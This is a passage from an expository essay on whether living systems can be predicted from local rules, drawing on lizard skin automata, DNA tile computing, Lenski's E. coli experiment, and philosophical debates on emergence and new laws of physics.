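Biologists can find a local rule in living tissue without modelling the whole organism, if they can watch the same parts for long enough. The skin of the ocellated lizard, *Timon lepidus*, is a clear example. Young lizards are brown with white spots. Over three or four years, their backs turn into a maze of black and green scales, each a single colour. In 2017 Manukyan, Milinkovitch and colleagues at the University of Geneva reported that the scales change colour according to the colours of their neighbours, much as cells in a cellular automaton do.

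### Measuring the lizard's rule

The scales form a roughly hexagonal grid, so most of them have six neighbours. The lizard grows to about four times its original length but keeps the same scales in the same arrangement. The mathematician Leah Edelstein-Keshet describes how the Geneva team used this to follow each scale for years. In outline, they measured the rule like this:

1. They scanned the lizards' backs in three dimensions, again and again. According to Scientific American's *How Lizards Get Their Spots*, they began when the animals were two weeks old and followed about 5,000 scales on each.
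2. A program corrected for the curve of the body, found the centre of every scale and matched it to the same scale in earlier scans.
3. For each scale, they recorded its colour, the colours of its neighbours and whether it had changed by a later scan.
4. They grouped the scales by colour and by number of green or black neighbours. The fraction of each group that changed gave the probability of a change in that situation.

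Physics Today's *The ocellated lizard is a computer game come to life* reports some of the results from three lizards. Over a month or so, a green scale with only green neighbours has about a 50 per cent chance of turning black, while one with two or fewer green neighbours has almost no chance.

About 1,500 scales changed colour. By the end, a green scale typically had four black neighbours and two green ones, while a black scale had three of each. Each border between a green scale and a black one is shared by one scale of each colour, so four times the number of green scales must roughly equal three times the number of black ones. The adult therefore has about four black scales for every three green.

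Unlike rule 30 or the Game of Life, the lizard's rule gives only probabilities. Zakany, Smirnov and Milinkovitch (2022), in *Lizard Skin Patterns and the Ising Model*, mention other differences: the steps get longer as the animal grows, and 10 to 15 per cent of the scales sit at irregularities in the grid. They also report that 10 to 15 steps are enough to produce an adult pattern. A computer can run that many steps almost instantly, so it hardly matters whether the process has a shortcut. No one has shown that the lizard's rule is universal, as rule 110 is.

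### How pigment cells produce the rule

Each scale contains many pigment cells, which cannot count the neighbouring scales. The rule comes from reaction and diffusion, a process Alan Turing proposed in 1952, in which substances that affect each other and spread at different speeds form patterns by themselves. The Geneva team adapted a model of zebrafish stripes that has two kinds of cell, black and yellow. At short range, each kind suppresses the other, so a small area tends to become all one colour. Black cells also increase a signal that spreads further and suppresses other black cells, while yellow cells reduce it. A green scale among green neighbours therefore receives little of this signal, so black cells can take over the scale.

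By itself, this process would make smooth bands that did not follow the edges of the scales. But the skin between scales is only about 30 per cent as thick as the scales, so little passes from one scale to the next. Concentrations even out within a scale and change sharply at its border.

In 2017 the team had built this effect into a flat model by cutting diffusion by more than 80 per cent at the edges of the scales. Fofonjka and Milinkovitch (2021), in *Reaction-diffusion in a growing 3D domain of skin scales*, dropped that assumption. They photographed a piece of real skin slice by slice, rebuilt its shape in a computer and simulated the process in that shape with the same diffusion rate everywhere. Each scale still took a single colour. Two other standard reaction-diffusion models gave the same result on a grid of idealised scales, which suggests that the shape of the skin matters more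 here than the details of the chemistry. The 2017 model had also predicted that a large enough scale would have a pattern inside it, and most of the lizard's large tail scales do.

The lizard's automaton is therefore an approximate coarse-graining of its pigment cells, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact coarse rules.

### A description borrowed from magnets

The measured rule needs 16 probabilities, one for each colour and each number of same-coloured neighbours from none to seven. Zakany and colleagues found that two numbers are enough to describe the patterns it eventually produces. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed in the 1920s for magnetic materials, where each site points either up or down. Count a green scale as +1 and a black one as −1. The probability of a whole pattern is then proportional to

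exp(−0.457*S* − 0.51*M*),

where *M* is the sum of all the scales' values. To get *S*, multiply the two values in each pair of neighbours and add up the results. Each pair of the same colour adds 1 to *S*, and each mixed pair subtracts 1. Patterns with many mixed pairs and more black scales than green are therefore more likely. The formula also gives the odds for a single scale when we know its six neighbours:

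| Green neighbours | Odds for the scale in the middle |
|---|---|
| 6 | black about 670 times as likely as green |
| 4 | black about 17 times as likely |
| 3 | black about 2.8 times as likely |
| 2 | green about 2.2 times as likely as black |
| 0 | green about 87 times as likely |

The preference switches between two and three green neighbours, which fits the observation that green scales with two or fewer green neighbours hardly ever change.

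Three scales that all touch each other can't all have different colours, because there are only two. So no pattern can give every pair of neighbouring scales different colours, and an enormous number of patterns come about equally close. This helps explain why adult lizards look alike although their patterns differ in detail. Zakany and colleagues suggest that natural selection acts on the general look, which probably helps to hide the lizard's outline, and that the position of any particular black scale doesn't matter.

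The fit is informative because many sets of probabilities would not match any Ising model. But Zakany and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little insight into what the cells are doing.

### Predicting individual scales

Jahanbakhsh and Milinkovitch (2022), in *Modeling convergent scale-by-scale skin color patterning in multiple species of lizards*, tried to predict the final colour of every scale on particular animals from five species. They compared two models that involve chance, the automaton and the Ising model, with a deterministic reaction-diffusion model. All three predicted the adults' neighbour counts about equally well, but the reaction-diffusion model was clearly better at predicting the colours of individual scales.

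They measured the error as the average difference between a scale's predicted and actual colour, as a percentage of the difference between full green and full black. For one ocellated lizard, the reaction-diffusion model's error was 35.5 per cent when they rounded each young scale's colour to green or black. It fell to 23.6 per cent when they used the exact shades, about 15 points below the error of the two models that involve chance. Some of the automaton's randomness therefore comes from rounding, which discards information in a young scale's exact shade that helps predict its later colour.

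Jahanbakhsh and Milinkovitch then looked for the source of the remaining 23.6 per cent. They simulated 1,000 pieces of skin with realistic irregularities in thickness, which they had not been able to measure on the living animals. These irregularities alone caused an average error of 8.5 per cent. They also compared several reasonable ways of measuring a young scale's colour. The results differed by only 2 to 4 per cent, but in the model these differences grew to between 11 and 21 per cent by adulthood. Adding the two errors is crude, but together they are large enough to account for the whole shortfall.

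The same explanation worked for three of the other species. It did not work for Standing's day gecko, where the two sources of error added up to about 12 per cent but the actual error was 22 per cent. The gecko's scales seem to have three or four colours instead of two, so the model is probably too simple. In all five species, the known causes of failure are missing measurements, small errors that grow, and a model that leaves something out, and nothing in the results points to the lack of a shortcut as a cause.

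### Running elementary rules with DNA

Researchers found the lizard's rule by observation, but with DNA they can choose a rule in advance and build molecules that carry it out. In *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004) did this for rule 90, which produces nested triangles when it starts from a single 1.

Their building block was a tile, a small, stiff bundle of DNA strands with four short loose ends. A loose end sticks only to an end with the matching sequence. The tiles work as follows:

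1. There is one kind of tile for each line of the rule's table. Its two lower ends match a particular pair of inputs, such as 0 and 1, and its two upper ends present the result to the next layer.
2. A long strand of DNA holds the starting row.
3. The temperature is close to the crystal's melting point, at about 40 °C. A tile that matches at only one end soon falls off, but one that matches at both usually stays. Each place in the crystal therefore selects the tile with the correct result.
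4. As layers build up, the crystal becomes a picture of the automaton's history, with one row for each step.

With an atomic force microscope, Rothemund and colleagues saw triangles containing 100 to 200 correct tiles. Between 1 and 10 per cent of tiles were wrong. Even at the lower rate, the chance that 200 tiles in a row are all correct is only 13 per cent. Each mistake also starts another triangle pattern, which combines with the intended one.

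*Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 355 DNA tiles from which a user picks about 100 to run a chosen procedure on six bits. The team ran 21 procedures, including sorting, checking whether a number is a multiple of 3, counting to 63, and rules 30 and 110, and all of them worked the first time. The procedure that tests whether the input has an odd number of 1s gave the right answer for all 64 possible inputs.

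The error rate was 0.03 per cent, or 1,419 mistakes in about 4.6 million attachments. At that rate, a run of 200 tiles has a 94 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. Part of the improvement came from replacing each logical tile with a block of four. A wrong tile then usually has no properly matching partners to complete the block, so it tends to fall off before the mistake becomes permanent. Growth was less reliable, as only 61 per cent of the starting structures produced a tube of tiles.

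These experiments show that carrying out a local rule requires only simple chemistry. Each part must attach only where two neighbours match it, and must then present a result for later parts to match. These requirements are not specific to rule 90. Rothemund and colleagues estimated that their kind of tile could handle about 20 different cell states, which is enough for several known universal automata. They point out that in an idealised version with no errors, no procedure can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a particular tile will ever join the crystal.

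The real crystals fall far short of that ideal. Rule 110 ran on a row of only three cells, which has eight possible states and so must start repeating within eight steps. People also designed every sequence. The work is strong evidence that molecules can carry out such rules, but it doesn't show that molecules in living cells do.

### Identical cells that become different

Two bacteria with the same genes in the same flask soon differ, unlike two runs of rule 30 from the same starting row, which always stay identical. In 2002 Michael Elowitz and colleagues measured how much of this difference between bacteria comes from chance events at individual genes. They gave *E. coli* bacteria two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, with identical control sequences.

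If cells differed only in their general condition, for example in how much protein-making machinery they had, a cell with more cyan would also have more yellow. Cells did differ in this way. But the amounts of cyan and yellow also differed within single cells, where both genes shared the same conditions. Those differences had to come from chance events at each gene, such as the moment when a molecule happened to bind to it. If *c* and *y* are the amounts of the two proteins in a cell, measured so that their averages are equal, the size *η* of this second kind of noise is given by

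*η*² = average of (*c* − *y*)² / (2 × average *c* × average *y*).

It was about 5 per cent for fully active genes and several times larger when the cells kept the genes mostly switched off.

This kind of noise matters most when numbers are small. If molecules appear independently and at random, the typical deviation is the square root of the average number. A cell that has 10 of some molecule on average will often have three more or three fewer, a deviation of about a third. With an average of 10,000, the typical deviation is 1 per cent.

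Noise therefore causes a kind of unpredictability that the elementary rules don't have. Even with unlimited computing power, someone who knows a bacterium's genes and the number of each kind of molecule in it can give only probabilities for what it will do next. Knowing the position and motion of every molecule would remove some of this uncertainty, but nobody can measure a living cell that finely.

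Averages over many cells can be easy to predict for the same reason. If each cell's protein level typically differs from the mean by 30 per cent and the cells vary independently, the average over a million cells will typically be off by only 0.03 per cent. Woods and colleagues built an example with their DNA tiles. Two tiles competed for the same place in a growing tube, which worked like tossing a biased coin. Each tube made two tosses. If the results were the same, it repeated both tosses, and if they differed, it kept the second result. Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, so the final result is fair however biased the coin is. Nobody could predict whether a particular tube would end up with a stripe, but close to half of them did, even when one tile was about nine times as likely to attach as the other.

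Noise also limits how long a system can carry out an exact computation. A DNA crystal that ran rule 110 on a wide row, with about one mistake in every 3,200 tiles, would go wrong long before it reached most of the distant steps we might ask about. Statistics that hardly depend on the starting state often remain predictable. When Jahanbakhsh and Milinkovitch started their lizard models from 5,000 random patterns, the neighbour counts still ended up fairly close to those of the real adult. This happened in the reaction-diffusion model too, so a system can lose information about its starting state even without noise. However, Peter Gács proved in 1986 that a one-dimensional automaton can correct the errors that noise causes and go on computing. Living cells also repair their DNA, which is one reason a bacterium's history can affect its descendants thousands of generations later.

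### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

In 1988 Richard Lenski of Michigan State University started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply until the sugar runs out. That takes between six and seven generations, because the population must grow about a hundredfold and doubles with each generation. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, the laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations. Researchers can revive them later and let them evolve again.

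The solution contains plenty of citrate as well as sugar, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't bring the citrate into the cell. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that Zachary Blount, a member of the laboratory, searched one population's samples and found no citrate users in the first 31,000 generations. They made up 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent within another 1,000 generations, but then nearly died out. In his thesis, Blount dates the main change to shortly after generation 33,000, when the population grew several-fold. The new ability came from a duplicated stretch of DNA, which switched on a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell.

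Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. The mutation might have been so rare that it could have struck any population at any time. Or it might have been a more ordinary mutation that had this effect only after earlier ones. In the first case, bacteria from early samples should evolve citrate use as readily as bacteria from late ones. They tested this in three sets of replays:

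| Replay experiment | Cultures | Cultures that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| First: 3,700 more generations in the original solution | 72 | 4 |
| Second: cells spread on plates with citrate as food | 340 | 5 |
| Third: a larger version of the second | 2,800 | 8 |

Blount and colleagues tested trillions of cells from both the ancestor and samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, but none of the 17 successes came from these cells, as The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* also reports. All the successes came from generation 20,000 or later. Some change by then had made citrate use more likely to evolve. The largest of the three experiments was not statistically convincing by itself, but the three together were. Most replays from late samples also failed, so the population's history increased the chance of evolving citrate use but did not guarantee it.

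Growth conditions mattered as well as history. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew ordinary *E. coli* with citrate as nearly its only food, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that can use a little citrate has to compete for sugar with relatives that may grow faster. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues conclude that the change depended on the population keeping its potential for citrate use until this competition eased. They note that only one of the 12 populations had made the change after 30 years.

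Other changes happened in all 12. The bacteria came to grow faster than their ancestor, their cells became larger, and they lost the ability to feed on a sugar called ribose. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski described the average fitness of the populations (their growth rate in direct competition with the ancestor) with the formula

fitness after *t* generations = (*bt* + 1)ᵃ,

where *a* and *b* are constants. When they set the constants using only the first 20,000 generations, the formula accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000. It did so without any information about which mutations would occur.

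*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations of bacteria that had run out of food often adapted in the same ways. But whether a mutation was useful frequently depended on which mutations had come before it.

### Rules that change

An automaton's rule and its list of possible states stay the same throughout a run. In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues argue that living things lack this stability and are therefore irreducible to a higher degree. They distinguish three orders:

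- First-order irreducibility occurs in physical systems such as gases, and in automata. The rules and the possible states are fixed, and prediction is difficult because many parts interact.
- Second-order irreducibility occurs in living systems, where the rules and possible states change as the system does. Evolution creates new traits, the usefulness of a trait depends on the surroundings, and individuals differ. Beckage and colleagues compare individual variation to an automaton in which white cells with identical neighbours follow different rules.
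- Third-order irreducibility occurs in human societies, where people also imagine new possibilities and act on them.

They accept that we can still predict irreducible systems by giving up detail, but they expect this to cost more detail at each level.

The citrate experiment seems to fit the second order. For 31,000 generations, a model of the population could have treated citrate as something the bacteria never eat, and then this stopped being true. But the chemistry of DNA and citrate had not changed, only the summary of it. Similarly, when Wolfram let a program mutate the tables of his automata, their rules kept changing while the computer running the program followed the same instructions throughout. A rule that changes at one level can therefore result from fixed rules at a lower one. Beckage and colleagues would reply that no algorithm can list in advance all the uses a biological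 trait might have. This much stronger claim belongs to the debate over whether evolution has governing laws, and the citrate experiment doesn't test it.

The phrase "more irreducible" is also hard to interpret. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, a system is either irreducible or not, and Beckage and colleagues propose no way to measure how much detail is lost in a prediction. Their expectation is plausible for a forest or an economy. But two numbers summarise the adult lizard's pattern, and one short formula predicted 30,000 generations of bacterial fitness, so useful forecasts of living systems can sometimes be simple.

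A bacterium's future also depends on food, temperature and other organisms that have yet to arrive, whereas a run of rule 30 needs no input after its first row. Predicting the bacterium means predicting these too, and faster computers can't supply that information. But a steady supply from outside can make some things easier to predict. In Lenski's flasks, the daily dose of sugar limits the number of bacteria, so one can estimate the population each evening without knowing anything about individual cells. In the population that evolved the ability to use citrate, this estimate worked for about 33,000 generations, until the bacteria began living on the citrate that had been in the flask from the first day.

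## Arguments over whether life needs new laws of physics

Nobody can start from a list of a bacterium's molecules and the laws of physics and derive what the bacterium will do. Some scientists and philosophers have concluded that the laws must be incomplete. In its simplest form, their reasoning goes like this:

1. An organism consists entirely of molecules.
2. Nobody can derive its behaviour from the laws that those molecules follow elsewhere.
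3. Therefore, something beyond those laws must be at work in it.

The Game of Life shows that this argument is invalid as it stands. People learned the fate of the R pentomino only by running it, yet the pattern follows nothing beyond Conway's rule. To support the conclusion, the second step would have to be that nobody could do the derivation, even with complete data and unlimited computing power.

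People who think life needs more than known physics can mean different things. Some mean a new force, which would make some atoms in an organism move differently from the way known laws predict. Only a new force would mean that present physics is wrong about living matter. Others mean a new principle, which could leave the motion of every atom unchanged and still explain something those laws don't cover, as natural selection does. Still others have only found a limit on prediction, but undecidable questions arise within known physics too.

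### Bedau's weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) uses the idea of weak emergence to resolve an apparent contradiction: emergent phenomena are supposed to both depend on the processes beneath them and be independent of them. A weakly emergent state depends on the local rule because the rule produces it, but is independent in the sense that studying the rule cannot replace running a simulation. For an organism, the simulation would also need a record of everything that enters the body and every chance event inside it.

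One of Bedau's examples is whether a pattern in Life produces a glider within 100 steps. An empty grid obviously doesn't, but he thinks that for most random patterns one has to run the pattern to find out. Of two random patterns that he ran, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115. Running many such patterns shows how often gliders appear. This gives a statistical law that nobody has derived from Life's rule, although the rule determines every case.

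He also describes a model of evolution designed by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simulated creatures search for food and pass on their genes. Bedau and his colleagues gave each creature a gene for its own mutation rate. The program did not specify what the rates should be, but selection brought them down to roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, where a population could keep useful genes and still try new ones. At step 333,333 of one run, the program scrambled all the genes that controlled behaviour. Mutation rates rose while the population adapted again, and then fell.

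Some defenders of stronger forms of emergence say that a whole can act on its own parts. Weak emergence also allows this, without breaking any local rule. Bedau describes a glider gun that fires every 46 steps, so that one cell in the gliders' path is live for four steps as each glider arrives and then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, but the cell's own state and its eight neighbours still determine each change. The gun and its cells are not competing causes, because the gun consists of those cells.

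Describing the source as a gun also explains something that a cell-by-cell account leaves out. A messy pattern might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, but we would have no reason to expect a seventh unless we knew the pattern was a gun. We would then also know that many other arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream.

Bedau has no proof that the R pentomino needs simulation, but that hardly matters here, because Conway's rule determines everything in Life whether or not a shortcut exists. Life doesn't show whether organisms follow only known laws, though. We know that Life has no hidden law because Conway chose its rule, and we can't rule out hidden laws of nature in the same way.

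*Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that Bedau's definition describes what people can know, not what exists. It offers a reading of the definition that avoids the objection. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) divides emergence into a weak form that is compatible with everything being physical and a strong form that is not. She distinguishes them by their causal powers, without reference to prediction. A weakly emergent thing has only some of the powers of the physical arrangement it depends on, while a strongly emergent thing has at least one new power.

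### Dennett on real patterns

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. This opposes the view, which someone who accepts Bedau's answer could still hold, that only the cells are real and gliders are a convenient fiction. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. A complete list takes 900 bits. Describing the alternating blocks takes far fewer, even if nine dots are wrong and we list each of them at about 10 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them individually takes more than 2,000 bits, but an efficient code can still describe the picture in about 730. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code is shorter on average than the complete list, so there is no longer a pattern.

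We can predict what a glider will do without counting any cell's neighbours. A player who sees one approach an eater can predict that it will usually be gone four steps later, although stray debris may hit the eater first. Dennett extends this to a Turing machine built in Life that plays chess. Somebody who knows what the machine is for can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way. We can predict that a person will duck when somebody throws a brick at them, although we could never trace the signals through their nerves.

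Dennett's definition doesn't quite fit his best example. The starting pattern and Conway's rule are already a very short description of an entire run, and mentioning gliders doesn't make it any shorter. Gliders do make a run easier to predict, with a small risk of error. They are good evidence that a higher-level description can be useful and accurate, and they require no force or law beyond Conway's rule.

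### Anderson on rebuilding the world

Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, applied a similar idea to real matter in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern minds, bodies and everything else, but denied that anybody who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them.

His first example was ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The relevant laws treat the pyramid and its mirror image alike. The molecule inverts as the nitrogen atom slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back, about 30 billion times a second, so a state of the molecule that doesn't change with time must be an equal mixture of both forms. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule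 with about 40 atoms never inverts in practice, so sugars made by living things keep their left- or right-handed form.

The large molecule therefore lacks a symmetry that the laws governing it have, which physicists call broken symmetry. We can't predict from the laws alone which form the sugar will have, because that depends on its history. Superconductivity, in which some cold materials conduct electricity without resistance, is a less obvious case. According to Anderson, physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so.

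These examples show only that reconstruction is difficult. Anderson argued that one would first have to solve a problem with infinitely many particles and then apply the answer to a finite object, but a computer can simulate a finite object directly. Quantum chemists now calculate how fast an ammonia molecule turns inside out. They usually begin by fixing the positions of the atomic nuclei, though, so they still rely on the idea of a pyramid, as Anderson said they would. Broken symmetry is a new principle in the sense that nobody had found it by reading the basic equations, but it is compatible with them.

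McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, builds on Anderson by calling a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't. For example, gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. McKenzie writes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. If McKenzie is right, even a proof that a cell's behaviour is unpredictable would not show that the cell had a new kind of property, let alone that it followed a new law.

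*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) proposes a way to measure what a larger scale contributes. For example, suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to one of those three, while state 4 always leads to itself, so knowing the present state often leaves the next one uncertain. If we treat states 1 to 3 as one group, the uncertainty disappears, because the group always leads to itself. The paper's score measures how much the present state tells us about the next, as a fraction of the maximum, with every present state counted equally. It is 0.41 for the four states and 1 for the two groups.

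They conclude that a larger scale can add to a system's causal workings even though it is reducible to the smaller one. Part of the gain in this example arises because grouping states 1 to 3 cuts their combined weight from three-quarters to half. The score can't rise if each detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. The score may be a good guide to which scale a scientist should study, but it doesn't change how the system moves from one state to the next.

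### Broad's laws for wholes

The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) that when ordinary matter is arranged in certain ways, the whole may have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. One could discover such a property only by examining a whole of that kind. The law linking the arrangement to the property, which Broad called a trans-ordinal law, would be as basic as any law of physics. He rejected the idea that organisms contain a special living ingredient.

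The philosopher Timothy O'Connor uses variants of Life as toy models of both weak and strong emergence. Suppose a programmer secretly adds a clause to Conway's rule: the centre cell of any complete glider gun stays live, whatever its neighbours do. A cell and its eight neighbours can be in 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. A player could test all 512 in small patterns, confirm Conway's rule every time, and still mispredict the gun's behaviour. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would still be running the wrong rule.

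Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls such clauses configurational laws, a term he takes from Brian McLaughlin. He points out that we could make the low-level rule complete again by writing the special case into it. In this example, the new rule would have to refer to cells far beyond a cell's immediate neighbours.

Broad's view is therefore coherent, and where it concerns behaviour, it amounts to proposing a new force that would make matter act differently inside certain wholes. He had good reason to take it seriously in 1925, when nobody could deduce how chemical compounds behave from the properties of their elements. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together. McLaughlin argued in 1992 that discoveries like this one brought down the school of British philosophers to which Broad belonged, rather than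 any philosophical mistake.

O'Connor defended a form of strong emergence in 1994, and some people still propose new laws for consciousness, so Zwirn goes too far in writing that nobody defends that school's position any more. But Bedau found that defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about 25 years old. If organisms had such powers, biologists would probably have found more examples.

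### What Schrödinger meant

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in *What Is Life?* (1944) that living matter probably involves unknown "other laws of physics". In the same sentence, he said that living matter still obeys the established laws and that the new ones would become part of physics once discovered. Even so, people often quote him in support of a special force.

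Schrödinger was trying to explain heredity. Many physical laws are reliable only because they average over enormous numbers of atoms. By the same square-root rule that applies to molecules in a bacterium, anything that depends on only 1,000 atoms should fluctuate by about 3 per cent. Schrödinger thought a gene might contain about that many atoms, yet families pass on the same features for centuries. Heredity seemed to produce order from existing order, as a clock does, rather than by averaging disorder.

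Schrödinger compared the physicist who studies life to an engineer who knows only steam engines and comes across an electric motor. The engineer recognises the copper and the iron, and concludes that they work in an unfamiliar way rather than that a ghost drives the motor. Schrödinger proposed that a gene is a large molecule, an "aperiodic crystal" with an irregular sequence of parts. Its atoms stay in place because, under quantum mechanics, they can rearrange only by crossing an energy barrier, which rarely happens at body temperature. Near the end of *What Is Life?*, he wrote that the new principle involved in life was quantum theory again.

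Schrödinger proposed a new principle compatible with known physics, but most of it turned out to be known physics. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, fits his description well. Max Delbrück, the physicist whose model of the gene Schrödinger had used, hoped that biology would run into a paradox that required new physics. In 1968 Delbrück's colleague Gunther Stent reviewed the rise of molecular biology and reported that no such paradox had turned up.

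### Rosen and the computable loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no Turing machine can simulate an organism. Enzymes turn food into the molecules an organism needs, but they wear out, so something in the organism has to make new ones, something has to make that, and so on. An organism avoids an endless series of makers by forming a loop in which its own products do all these jobs. Rosen thought no algorithm could contain such a loop, because the definition of each part would presuppose the others.

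Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart gave a counterexample in 2009. They expressed Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In this language a function can take any function as its input, including itself. Circular definitions are therefore easy to write. For any operation *F*, define

*g*(*x*) = *F*(*x*(*x*)).

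Putting *g* in place of *x* gives *g*(*g*) = *F*(*g*(*g*)), so *F* leaves *g*(*g*) unchanged. Programmers use a similar trick to write programs that print their own text.

Mossio and colleagues acknowledged that the loop may not capture everything important about life, and that a richer definition might create obstacles to computing. But the loop was Rosen's reason for saying that organisms can't be simulated, and it isn't a good one. Whole-cell models also contain loops of this kind, since the simulated cell uses proteins to make more proteins. Rosen claimed that simulation has a limit and that physics needed a broader theory of organisation, though he did not propose a new force. The counterexample undermines the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

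*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) tries to defend part of Rosen's idea. They accept that organisms are physical, but say that biologists need new mathematics because organisms contain models of themselves and change their own rules. In their view, self-reference leads to paradox only if we ignore time. An organism's present model of itself helps to shape its later self, which has a new model, so the process doesn't return to its starting point.

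Abramsky and colleagues also say that Turing machines leave out this continuing process because they produce fixed, timeless results, but not every computation does. The machines Turing described in 1936 were meant to go on printing digits for ever. Abramsky and colleagues recommend self-modifying algorithms and genetic programming, in which programs evolve by mutation and selection, and both run on ordinary computers. Their proposals may well lead to better descriptions of organisms, but they are not evidence that organisms do something no algorithm can imitate.

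### Whether any law entails the course of evolution

In 2012 Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argued for almost the opposite of a new law of life. According to their *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere*, no law at all entails the course of evolution. The argument has four steps:

1. To predict a system from a law, a physicist first lists the quantities that describe it. These define all its possible states, and the law then determines a path through them.
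2. In evolution, the quantities that matter concern organs, functions and ways of living, and new ones keep appearing.
3. Nobody can list these in advance, any more than one can list every possible use of a screwdriver.
4. Therefore, nobody can write down a law whose solution is the course of evolution.

Their main example is the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that many fish use to control their depth and that evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it exists, a worm or a bacterium might evolve to live only in swim bladders. The three authors call this enablement because the bladder only makes that way of life possible and was not shaped by selection to house worms.

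Even if nobody can list future organs and functions, the matter involved could still follow a law. In 1970 nobody could have listed all the objects that people would later build in the Game of Life, or their uses. Yet the grid's possible states were known from the start, and the rule entailed everything that happened. Similarly, the positions and motions of a fish's molecules can follow known laws even while biologists keep having to invent new words for its organs.

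Longo and colleagues can reply that we can't tell from a list of molecules which of them make up an organ. They can add that quantum chance contributes to mutations, so physical laws don't fix a single course for evolution either. Both points are correct, but quantum chance is part of known physics, and what counts as an organ is a matter of description. Their argument makes a plausible case that prediction in the language of biology is limited. That limit would not require a new force, and it would still allow useful laws about particular quantities, such as the formula for fitness in Lenski's bacteria.

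### Davies and Walker on information

The physicists Sara Walker and Paul Davies come closer to asking for new laws. In *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2013), they argued that life began when information gained control over matter. What a cell builds depends on its DNA sequence, and the same sequence can have different effects in different cells. In a later essay, *The "Hard Problem" of Life*, they said they suspected a full explanation of how information affects the world would not reduce to known physical principles.

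One possibility Sara Walker and Paul Davies have explored is a law that changes with the state of the system. In 2017, with Alyssa Adams and Hector Zenil, they tested this idea on elementary cellular automata. A ring of *w* cells with a fixed rule must start repeating within 2ʷ steps. They let one ring, representing an organism, change its rule according to its own state and the state of a second ring, representing the environment. The first ring could then run for longer than 2ʷ steps without repeating, and could pass through sequences of states that no single elementary rule produces.

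But a single unchanging program updates both rings and the choice of rule, as in Wolfram's runs with mutating automata, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the basic laws of nature change.

Known physics already allows information to have physical effects. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A DNA sequence affects a cell through the shapes and electric charges of its parts, which ordinary chemistry describes. Walker and Davies have not given an equation that predicts how a molecule in a cell would depart from known laws. Without one, it's hard to tell whether they are proposing a new force or a new principle that doesn't change how any atom moves.

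Walker's later work with the chemist Leroy Cronin is more definite. They count the fewest joining steps needed to build an object, reusing any pieces already made. The word ABRACADABRA takes seven steps, because ABRA can be built once and used twice. In 2021 Cronin, Walker and their colleagues reported that, among about 100 molecules and samples, only those from living things scored above about 15. Other researchers have since calculated high scores for some mineral structures, so the threshold is in dispute. The score is still a proposed sign of life that people can test, and it does not require atoms to behave differently.

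### Carroll's case that everyday physics is complete

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know all the laws that govern the matter in our bodies. These make up what he calls the Core Theory, the standard model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity. He accepts that physicists still don't understand dark matter or the centres of black holes, and makes his claim only for everyday conditions. In a 2021 paper, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, his case rests on these premises:

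- Quantum field theory is the right framework for everyday matter. It treats particles as vibrations in fields, and each field responds only to what is happening at its own location.
- Unknown processes at very high energies affect everyday matter only through a few constants, such as masses and charges, that physicists have already measured.
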